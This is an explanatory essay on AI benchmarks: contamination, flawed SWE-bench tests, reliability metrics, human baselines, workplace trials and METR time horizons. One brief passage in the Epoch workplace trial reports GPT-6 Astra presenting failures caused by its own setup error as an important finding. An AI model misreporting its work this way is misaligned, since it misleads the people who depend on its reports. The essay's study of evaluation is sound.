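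## What does passing a hard test show?

Forecasters can check a benchmark score on an agreed date, but most people who read about a score want to know what the system can do outside the test. How much the score shows about this depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. A driving test that people can pass by memorising the examiner's usual route has poor construct validity, because passing it doesn't show that they can drive safely on other roads.

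### A museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no finite dataset can stand for a general ability. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms hold an odd mixture of things, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues think that calling a benchmark a test of "language understanding" or "visual understanding" is the same kind of claim. The benchmark's questions come from a particular time and place, and they leave out most of what the name covers.

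GLUE's creators chose its language tasks by asking colleagues for ideas. They received about 30 and dropped those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. They didn't work from a list of the skills that understanding a language requires, and the final tasks barely tested some of those skills, such as handling negation. ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, took its categories almost unchanged from WordNet, an English word database built for another purpose. About 45% of its pictures came from the United States, and only about 1% each from China and India.

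These examples are persuasive, but the general argument about finite datasets would also rule out opinion polls. A pollster can get a decent estimate for a whole country from a thousand people because it is clear who lives there and the pollster can sample from them. Nobody has a similar list of all the tasks that make up language understanding, so benchmark makers can't draw a fair sample. They can come much closer for a narrow task such as transcribing English phone calls, and Raji and colleagues support benchmarks of that kind.

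Defenders of broad benchmarks reply that even a flawed measure is useful if everyone uses the same one. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet with new photographs, every model's accuracy fell but the ranking hardly changed. Scores on very different tests also tend to rise together. So even a badly chosen set of questions can show that one model is better than another, or that models have improved a lot in a year.

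Passing a hard test can't show that a model understands language. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". The defence based on rankings doesn't support a claim like that. Raji and colleagues don't deny that benchmarks are useful, so the two sides disagree mainly about what people may conclude from them.

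### Fresh questions

A model can also do well on a test because it has seen the questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI measured this on GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems that had been public since 2021. They had people write about 1,200 new problems without help from language models. The new problems matched the old ones in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them. A model that had learned to solve such problems should have done about equally well on both sets.

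The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the original problems word for word tended to drop further, which suggests that they had memorised some of those problems. The leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. They may well have seen the original problems too, but remembering the answers would have added little to their scores if they could already solve the problems.

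A video game provides a similar check on the models of late 2026. Slay the Spire, a strategy game, came out nearly a decade ago, so the models' training data includes a lot of writing about it. Epoch AI had the models play both the original and a sequel released in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs on the original's hardest setting and 35% on the sequel's.

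Astra did better on the sequel than on the original partly because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Top human players win an estimated 85% of runs on the original's hardest setting and 95% on the sequel's, which multiplies their odds of winning by about 3.4. If the easier setting had helped Astra as much, it would have won about 41% of runs on the sequel. Its actual win rate was six percentage points lower, which may be due to its prior knowledge of the original or to chance. That knowledge therefore explains little of Astra's ability to play the original.

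### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real bug reports in open-source software projects. A model gets the report and the project's code as it stood at the time, then writes a fix. A program runs the project's tests to check whether the bug is gone and everything else still works. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen these tasks, and in August 2024 it helped release 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

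In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The highest score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It picked 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

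In about a third of the 138, the tests required details that the bug report didn't mention. One set of tests looked for a function with a particular name, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In nearly a fifth, the tests checked for features that the report hadn't asked for.

About 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, so a model that followed the bug reports exactly might score no more than about 84%, three points above the record. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the report alone. In one of them, the tests required an option with a specific name, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. For some bugs, OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the task.

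Flawed tests and memorisation make each other worse. The flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified fail a model that follows the bug report but pass one that remembers the original fix. These errors could change the models' ranking as well as their scores, because they favour whichever model has memorised the most. The wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam lowered every model's score without changing the ranking much.

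OpenAI had a possible motive for dropping the benchmark, since its rival Anthropic held the record. But it was also criticising a dataset it had helped to make, and the tasks are public, so anyone can check its examples. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, and the other 362 are probably much sounder. Early scores, from when models also failed most of the sound tasks, are therefore more trustworthy than small differences between scores near 80%.

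### Sixteen right answers

Even an accurate score can hide how often a system makes mistakes that matter. Raji and colleagues quote the machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat. Mistakes also add up in longer jobs. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, it will make at least one mistake in about a third of its attempts.

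*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of reliability with 544 simple questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, arranged the questions in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations that keep the same logic but change the wording, objects or layout.

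Suppose a model tries each question in the mug family four times, and the variations are as follows.

| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Mugs without steam | 4 of 4 |
| The same question, worded differently | 4 of 4 |
| Candles without flames | 3 of 4 |
| Mugs in two rows | 4 of 4 |

The model gave 15 correct answers out of 16, so its single-try accuracy is 94%. It gets full credit on the lenient measure, family pass@4, because it answered every question correctly at least once, but no credit on the strict measure, family pass⁴, which requires all 16 answers to be right.

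The top five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% on the lenient measure, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict one. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) gives strict scores of 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model.

Astra's accuracy on single tries was 97.8%. If its mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have got sixteen answers in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). Its actual score was 92.4%, so its mistakes were concentrated in a few families and it was dependable on most of the others. Users can work around such weaknesses if they know which families are affected. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, mostly judging positions or counting objects in a picture. Longer reasoning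 helped much less with these questions than with text questions.

People would also find the strict measure hard. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Nobody can get all sixteen answers right more often than they get one right, so the average rater would probably have scored at most about 91% on the strict measure, slightly below Astra. The raters may have been careless, but the exam doesn't show that the best model is less reliable than a typical person.

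The exam also doesn't show how often models fail on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required "shock value", which meant a failure had to look absurd. The exam is useful for finding a model's weak spots and comparing models on them, but these weak spots come up far less often in ordinary use.

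### Nine people

SimpleBench, a set of over 200 multiple-choice questions, was for a long time one of the few text benchmarks on which ordinary people beat every model. Its questions cover physical and social situations, many with a trick in the wording, and require no more than high-school knowledge. The human baseline is 83.7%. The SimpleBench website used to carry the claim that this was higher than the score of every model tested, including the best, Claude Fable, at 81.9%. The website now has that claim struck out, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in the subtitle.

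The human baseline is the average score of nine people. If individual scores typically differ from the average by about 10 points, the standard error of the average is 10/√9, or 3.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval for such a small sample runs from about 76% to 91%. On that assumption, Claude Fable may already have been ahead of the average person when it scored 81.9%, and so may some earlier models. A model could also score 86% and still be behind. The makers describe the sample as small, but people tend to drop that caveat when they repeat the claim that humans are still ahead.

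More participants would make the average more precise, but wouldn't show which people to compare a model with. Someone deciding whether to use a model for a job needs to know how it compares with people who do that job.

### A trial at the office

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to make that comparison by testing whether AI could do parts of his own job. One task was to analyse some data and write a publishable article about it. *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes Claude Opus 4.5's article as acceptable on the surface but wrong in style and in some of its facts. Even after two rounds of comments, Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

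In October Epoch AI tried a larger version with six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without help. Staff held the results to the same requirements as a colleague's work.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's usual style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the graphic was hard to read.

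The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, the kind of work most benchmarks test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again none of the six met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index of benchmark results.

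Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of the October work if a person had submitted it, but that is a demanding standard, because employees' first drafts often need revision too. Epoch AI also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and now partly automates that step. If evaluators remove each task that models master, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready, however much of the original job it can do. The 11 tasks also come from one research organisation, so they are weak evidence about nursing or accounting, or even about research elsewhere.

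Even so, the trial is some of the best evidence on what high scores leave out, because it used real tasks and the people who normally judge them. It also gives the defenders of benchmarks some support, since scores roughly indicated which models would do best, though not whether any would be good enough. The October leaders were at or near the top of Epoch AI's index, and models with openly available weights, which generally score lower on benchmarks, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

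Results on the Remote Labor Index suggest that the gap is closing. The benchmark uses real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark was released, and that Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. Some of the rise may come from the harness, which the testers also improved.

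In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on this index and two similar tests to track how useful AI is. But they warn that high scores would not mean AI could take over whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. An employee often has to find out what the task is, who will use the result and what a colleague already tried.

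### Who moved the goalposts?

When critics point out what a successful system still can't do, others often accuse them of moving the goalposts. The accusation is almost as old as the field. In 1979 the writer Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who said of each new achievement that it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had similarly said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

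The complaint is sometimes fair. Someone who said that only a thinking machine could beat the world chess champion, and then decided after 1997 that chess required no thought, should at least admit they were wrong. The argument that every dataset leaves something out has a related weakness, because no score could count against it.

The critics can reply that everyone learned something from each success about what the test had left out. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that a machine that could play championship chess could also do much else. The gaps critics point to are often measurable. Two months after models passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, they failed nearly all of MATH, and eight months after they reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, they failed nearly all of ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra almost completely solved ARC-AGI-3 when its harness let it keep its earlier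 reasoning, but a month later it fell well short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.

The failures critics pointed to were real. But models later mastered both MATH and ARC-AGI-3, the second within six months, so anyone who took the early scores as proof of a permanent limit was wrong.

The timing of a critic's objection also matters. In the paper that introduced ARC, François Chollet argued that skill at a task isn't intelligence. A model passed the test's threshold five years later, so he can't have invented the objection in response. Developers are seldom accused of changing their standards after a result, although they often stop reporting a benchmark soon after presenting a high score on it as a milestone.

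In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who studies how people use AI at work, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He still finds areas where the model falls well behind people, but its weaknesses are no longer simple errors or made-up facts, and he finds them harder to describe. Weaknesses that are hard to describe are also hard to test for, so critics may struggle to say in advance what a system would have to do to change their minds.

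## Can a test be built that stays hard?

Most hard benchmarks have stopped being hard within a few years, and benchmark makers have tried several designs that might last longer. Some makers start with much harder tasks or keep replacing the questions. Others use a scale with no maximum score or set problems that nobody has solved.

### Harder from the first day

Konwinski (2024) compares good benchmarks to the small checks programmers run on their code, which fail until the code does what it should (*AI benchmarks should be like unit tests*). Such a benchmark should be designed so that the best AI systems fail it, so that engineers know what to work on. Konwinski's example was SWE-bench, on which the leading system then solved 12.5% of the tasks.

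El Filali and Bedar describe the "-200%" mindset of Ofir Press, who helped create SWE-bench. It means writing questions so hard that models would still score zero after becoming three times better.

The standard formula for test scores gives a rough idea of how much time this adds. Suppose all the questions are equally hard, a model's score rises from 10% to 90% when its ability rises 20 points on Epoch AI's index, and ability rises 14 points a year. The score would then take about 1.4 years to go from 10% to 90%.

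| Launch score | Time to reach 90% | Time spent below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | None |
| 1% | 2.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 0.1% | 3.0 years | 1.5 years |

Making the launch score ten times lower adds only about nine months to the time a test lasts. Scores stay below 10% for all of that extra time, and in that range it is hard to tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or luck.

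A low launch score can also be a bad sign. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 argues that aiming for the lowest possible score harms benchmarks in the long run. The post recommends that designers list every way someone could raise the score, because developers will find the simplest one. The history of Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath supports this. Both had many wrong answer keys, which make questions look extremely hard and can keep scores low even as models improve.

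### An exam made of finished jobs

*Agents' Last Exam*, released in June 2026 by a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, is an attempt to build a test of realistic work on which AI agents initially score near zero. More than 250 professionals helped build it, many by submitting completed projects that had taken them days or weeks. The AI agent gets up to five hours on a computer with the relevant software. In most cases, a program then compares its work with a reference version.

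Many tasks have a condition the agent must meet before it can earn any points. For example, a plan for a cutting machine's path scores zero if it would cause a collision. Otherwise, the score depends on how accurately the machine would cut the part.

The makers sorted the public tasks into three tiers. The table shows the share of tasks each system fully completed at launch and its average score on the hardest tier, including partial credit.

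| System | Easiest tier (67 tasks) | Broad tier (55 tasks) | Hardest tier (38 tasks) | Hardest tier, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0% | 11.2% |
| ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.9% | 20.0% | 2.6% | 11.4% |

The launch score of 2.6% on the hardest tier means a system completed one task out of 38. Codex had the best result across all tiers but completed none of the hardest tasks. That could easily be bad luck, because a system that completes 5% of such tasks on average would still score zero about one time in seven. Partial credit reduces the effect of luck, and it shows a clear gap between Claude Code and the other three systems even though no system completed more than one task.

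Hard tests are also expensive to run. Testing Claude Code on the 38 hardest tasks cost $840 and took 70 hours of computer time. Claude Code did not fully pass any of them. The makers recommend saving this tier for occasional milestone tests and using the easier tiers for routine comparisons.

They also had to leave out work that a program can't check. They would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" but accept a task to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the two versions. The exam therefore covers many professions but misses much of the judgment needed to decide what to make.

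### Fresh questions

Makers can also keep a test hard by changing its questions. Only 150 of the 1,490 tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* are public, and its makers plan to retire public tasks and replace them with private ones.

Facebook's AI researchers tried a more radical version in 2020 with Dynabench, a website where people wrote examples to fool a current model. A participant might write a clearly negative film review that the model would classify as positive. Other people checked the examples, researchers trained a better model on them, and that model became the next round's target. In principle, such a test can never saturate, because people keep adding examples until they can no longer fool the model.

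But each round used a different model and different questions, so scores from different rounds couldn't be compared directly. Dynabench also needed a steady supply of volunteers or paid workers. Facebook's parent company, Meta, handed it to the industry consortium MLCommons in 2022, and companies never made a habit of quoting Dynabench scores when they released models.

LiveBench, launched in June 2024, was easier to keep going. Its makers based the questions on recent mathematics contests, research papers and news articles, and used only those whose answers a program could check. They planned to replace about a sixth of the questions every month, though updates soon came less often. The best models scored below 65% at launch and later reached about 79%. New questions make it harder for a model to succeed by memorising answers, but models can still get better at that kind of question. Private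 test sets have the same limit. The one study that compared private with public benchmarks found no difference in saturation, although it included only four private ones.

Artificial Analysis replaces whole tests. The fifth version of its Intelligence Index, released in October 2026, dropped three tests, added two and upgraded three others, one of them to HLE-Diamond. For the first time, most of the weight (60%) comes from tests with private questions or answers. The company's methodology page now lists 14 retired tests, more than the nine in the index.

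Removing questions that models already answer reliably leaves more room for improvement, but it also lowers scores. CritPt is a set of research-level physics questions. Seven leading models answered 30 of the 70 questions in its second version correctly on all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis removed those 30 from the version it uses. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. If it can also answer the other 30, it would score about 84% on all 70, so a reader who compares its 72% with a score on the full set will underestimate the model.

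The choice of tests also changed how models compared. The best open-weights model was 3 points behind the leader under the previous version and 12 points behind under the new one. Harder tests may have revealed a gap that the old ones were too easy to show, or the new mix may favour the leading companies' models. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index at the same time to track models over the years on one continuous scale.

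### How long would it take a person?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. This measure has no maximum score, because a task could always be longer.

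METR first pays skilled professionals to do its tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. Each model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ),

where t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and k is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

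Suppose a model tries three tasks of each of four lengths, which makes 18 attempts per length.

| Human time | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 of 18 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 6 of 18 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 2 of 18 | 11% |

The curve fits these results exactly when h is two hours and k is 1. The model's 50% time horizon is therefore two hours, even though none of the tasks takes two hours. The same curve gives an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes.

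Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

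The people METR hires know little about each project beforehand, so its two-hour tasks are closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the code could do.

### Running out of long tasks

A scale with no upper limit still needs tasks near the level of the best models. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress.

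Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person instead of measuring it. Cotra describes the task set as nearly saturated. When a model passes almost every task, METR can no longer tell from the data at what task length the model's success rate falls to 50%. In May, METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

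Longer tasks take more human time to calibrate. If three professionals each attempted 30 tasks of 40 hours each, the work would take 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Some attempts would fail, so METR would need more of them to get a good average.

METR released a harder set of tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested, so human performance is less useful for measuring further progress.

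METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. Such tests may stay hard for longer, but people have to grade many of them, and experts may disagree.

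The length of a task is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

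The trend seems more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons after allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had hired more capable people for the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time.

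MirrorCode, the benchmark in which a model rebuilds an existing program, offers a different way to adjust difficulty. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Tom Adamczewski says he can make the task harder without changing the setup by choosing a larger program. Programs range from tens of lines of code to tens of millions in the Linux kernel. The hardest that Adamczewski had prepared by then had around 100,000 lines, and no model had completed one. He guessed that models could do even those with a larger computing budget, so MirrorCode may stop being hard sooner than the range of program sizes suggests.

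### Many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index goes on measuring after individual tests have saturated, because it can compare models that never took the same test.

Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 88%. B's odds of a correct answer are about seven times A's. On a harder test, B scores 12% and a newer model, C, scores 50%, so C's odds are about seven times B's. If both tests separate strong models from weak ones equally well, C's odds on either test should be about 50 times A's. C would then score about 98% on the easy test, and A would score about 2% on the hard one.

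This works only because B took both tests and scored well away from 0% and 100% on each. If every model either failed the hard test or got nearly full marks on the easy one, the link between the tests would be very weak. Epoch AI says a shortage of benchmarks covering a wide enough range of models limited its study of whether progress had accelerated.

The index has become useful to people who follow AI closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment that the scores of Anthropic's models on the index had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. No one could have made that comparison using a single test that saturated along the way.

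But the index depends on a supply of new hard tests, and it doesn't measure abilities that those tests leave out. Most of the tests have clear tasks and checkable answers, which may be why the two models with the highest index scores in November still didn't meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

### Problems without an answer key

A benchmark can use questions whose answers nobody knows, instead of hiding known answers. In 2026, Epoch AI followed its earlier, tiered benchmark with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved problems from mathematical research.

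For some problems, a program can check an answer even though nobody has found one. RSA-129 was such a problem. For Open Problems, the mathematician who contributes a problem also writes a program to verify solutions. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI says in the podcast that the main difficulty is finding problems that are unsolved, reasonably interesting, and solvable in a form that a computer can verify. The last requirement excludes much of mathematics, where the answer is a proof or a new theory.

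In March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of the problems, which was about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points). Because no person had solved it, there was no answer key to leak and no need for a human baseline. But an unsolved problem isn't always very hard. It may have interested few mathematicians, or somebody may have already solved it in a paper that everyone else overlooked.

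OpenAI attempted something much larger on 6 October 2026, when it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). As a benchmark score, 372 out of 4,000 would be about 9%. But "progress" could mean anything from a minor special case to most of a proof, and the problems varied greatly in difficulty and importance.

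The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check. That leaves roughly 400 for people to read. One mathematician spending two days on each would need more than three working years. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after one day because of a sign error.

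Computer checking removes most of this work. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a mathematician still has to check that the statement matches the original problem. Someone also has to find out whether the result is new and whether it matters. Graders of an ordinary exam don't have to answer these questions because its makers have already settled them.

### Do short-lived tests do any harm?

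Burnham doesn't think benchmarks need to last. He argues in the podcast that a test is valuable even if models solve it completely on the day it is released, because it turns a vague impression that AI has improved into a definite result. He also thinks benchmarks have more to measure now than when models could do very little.

Burnham recommends making small tests quickly. A team can release a few difficult examples, see how models do, and abandon the project if the models solve them all. He also suggests that if a researcher spends half a day trying to get AI to do a task and fails, that task could be the start of a benchmark.

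Adamczewski adds that the information becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful, so it makes sense to pay more for it. If every other test were saturated, a team with a good unsaturated one would have something extremely valuable. AI also helps build the tests, and Adamczewski guesses, with little confidence, that it doubles his speed.

Benchmarks can still be useful even if they don't stay hard for long. A company choosing a model this month doesn't need a test that will still be hard next year, and the Epoch Capabilities Index can link short-lived tests as long as enough models are evaluated on more than one of them.

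But quick tests have drawbacks that the argument doesn't fully address. FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam went through expert review, and later checks still found many errors. A test built in a few weeks could have more, or models could saturate it before anyone finds the errors. Researchers also pick tasks because today's models narrowly fail them. Models may soon solve many of those tasks, so the method tends to produce tests that don't last. GPQA, which Burnham praises for surviving two years and the arrival of reasoning models, was expensive and slow to make.

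Short-lived tests are also poor milestones. People need time to hear about a test, learn what a good score would mean and form an expectation that the result can confirm or contradict. If a test saturates within three months of its release, hardly anyone outside the field will have heard of it.

### What can a lay reader recognise?

In *Successful language model evals*, the AI researcher Jason Wei says that to catch on, a test must be easy to understand and have a single-number score. He can't think of a great test without such a score. Most of the strategies produce a number, but the numbers differ a lot in how much they mean to someone outside the field.

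| Test | Example result | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tier | 2.6% | Completed one of 38 professional projects |
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | 58 | Ahead of models with lower scores on the same version |
| METR time horizon | 27 hours | Expected to complete half of software tasks that take a skilled newcomer 27 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 | As capable as GPT-5 on a mix of tests |
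| FrontierMath: Open Problems | One problem solved | Did something that no mathematician had done |

Hours are the most familiar unit here, which probably helps explain why METR's graph became so popular. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the graph many people's first introduction to the idea that AI will be a big deal. But people also misread it, often by mistaking the horizon for how long an AI can work alone or how much of a job it can do. METR also expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work, so a horizon of one working day or one month is less of a landmark than it sounds.

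Solving an open problem is easier to recognise, but only if people had already heard of the problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean's community certified in November 2026, made news because the problem had been open since 1859. A solution to an obscure question about hypergraphs may mean no more to most readers than another point on an index. Benchmark makers can't make a new problem famous, and few famous problems remain whose solutions a program could check.

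Professional work may be a better source of new milestones. *Agents' Last Exam* uses "last" partly to mean that an agent which passes is competent enough for sustained work in a profession. Anyone could understand the claim that an agent "can do an accountant's projects", and accountants could dispute it. However, the exam has no official pass mark for this level of competence, and its tasks are spread across 55 fields, with an average of about 27 per field, fewer than three of them public.
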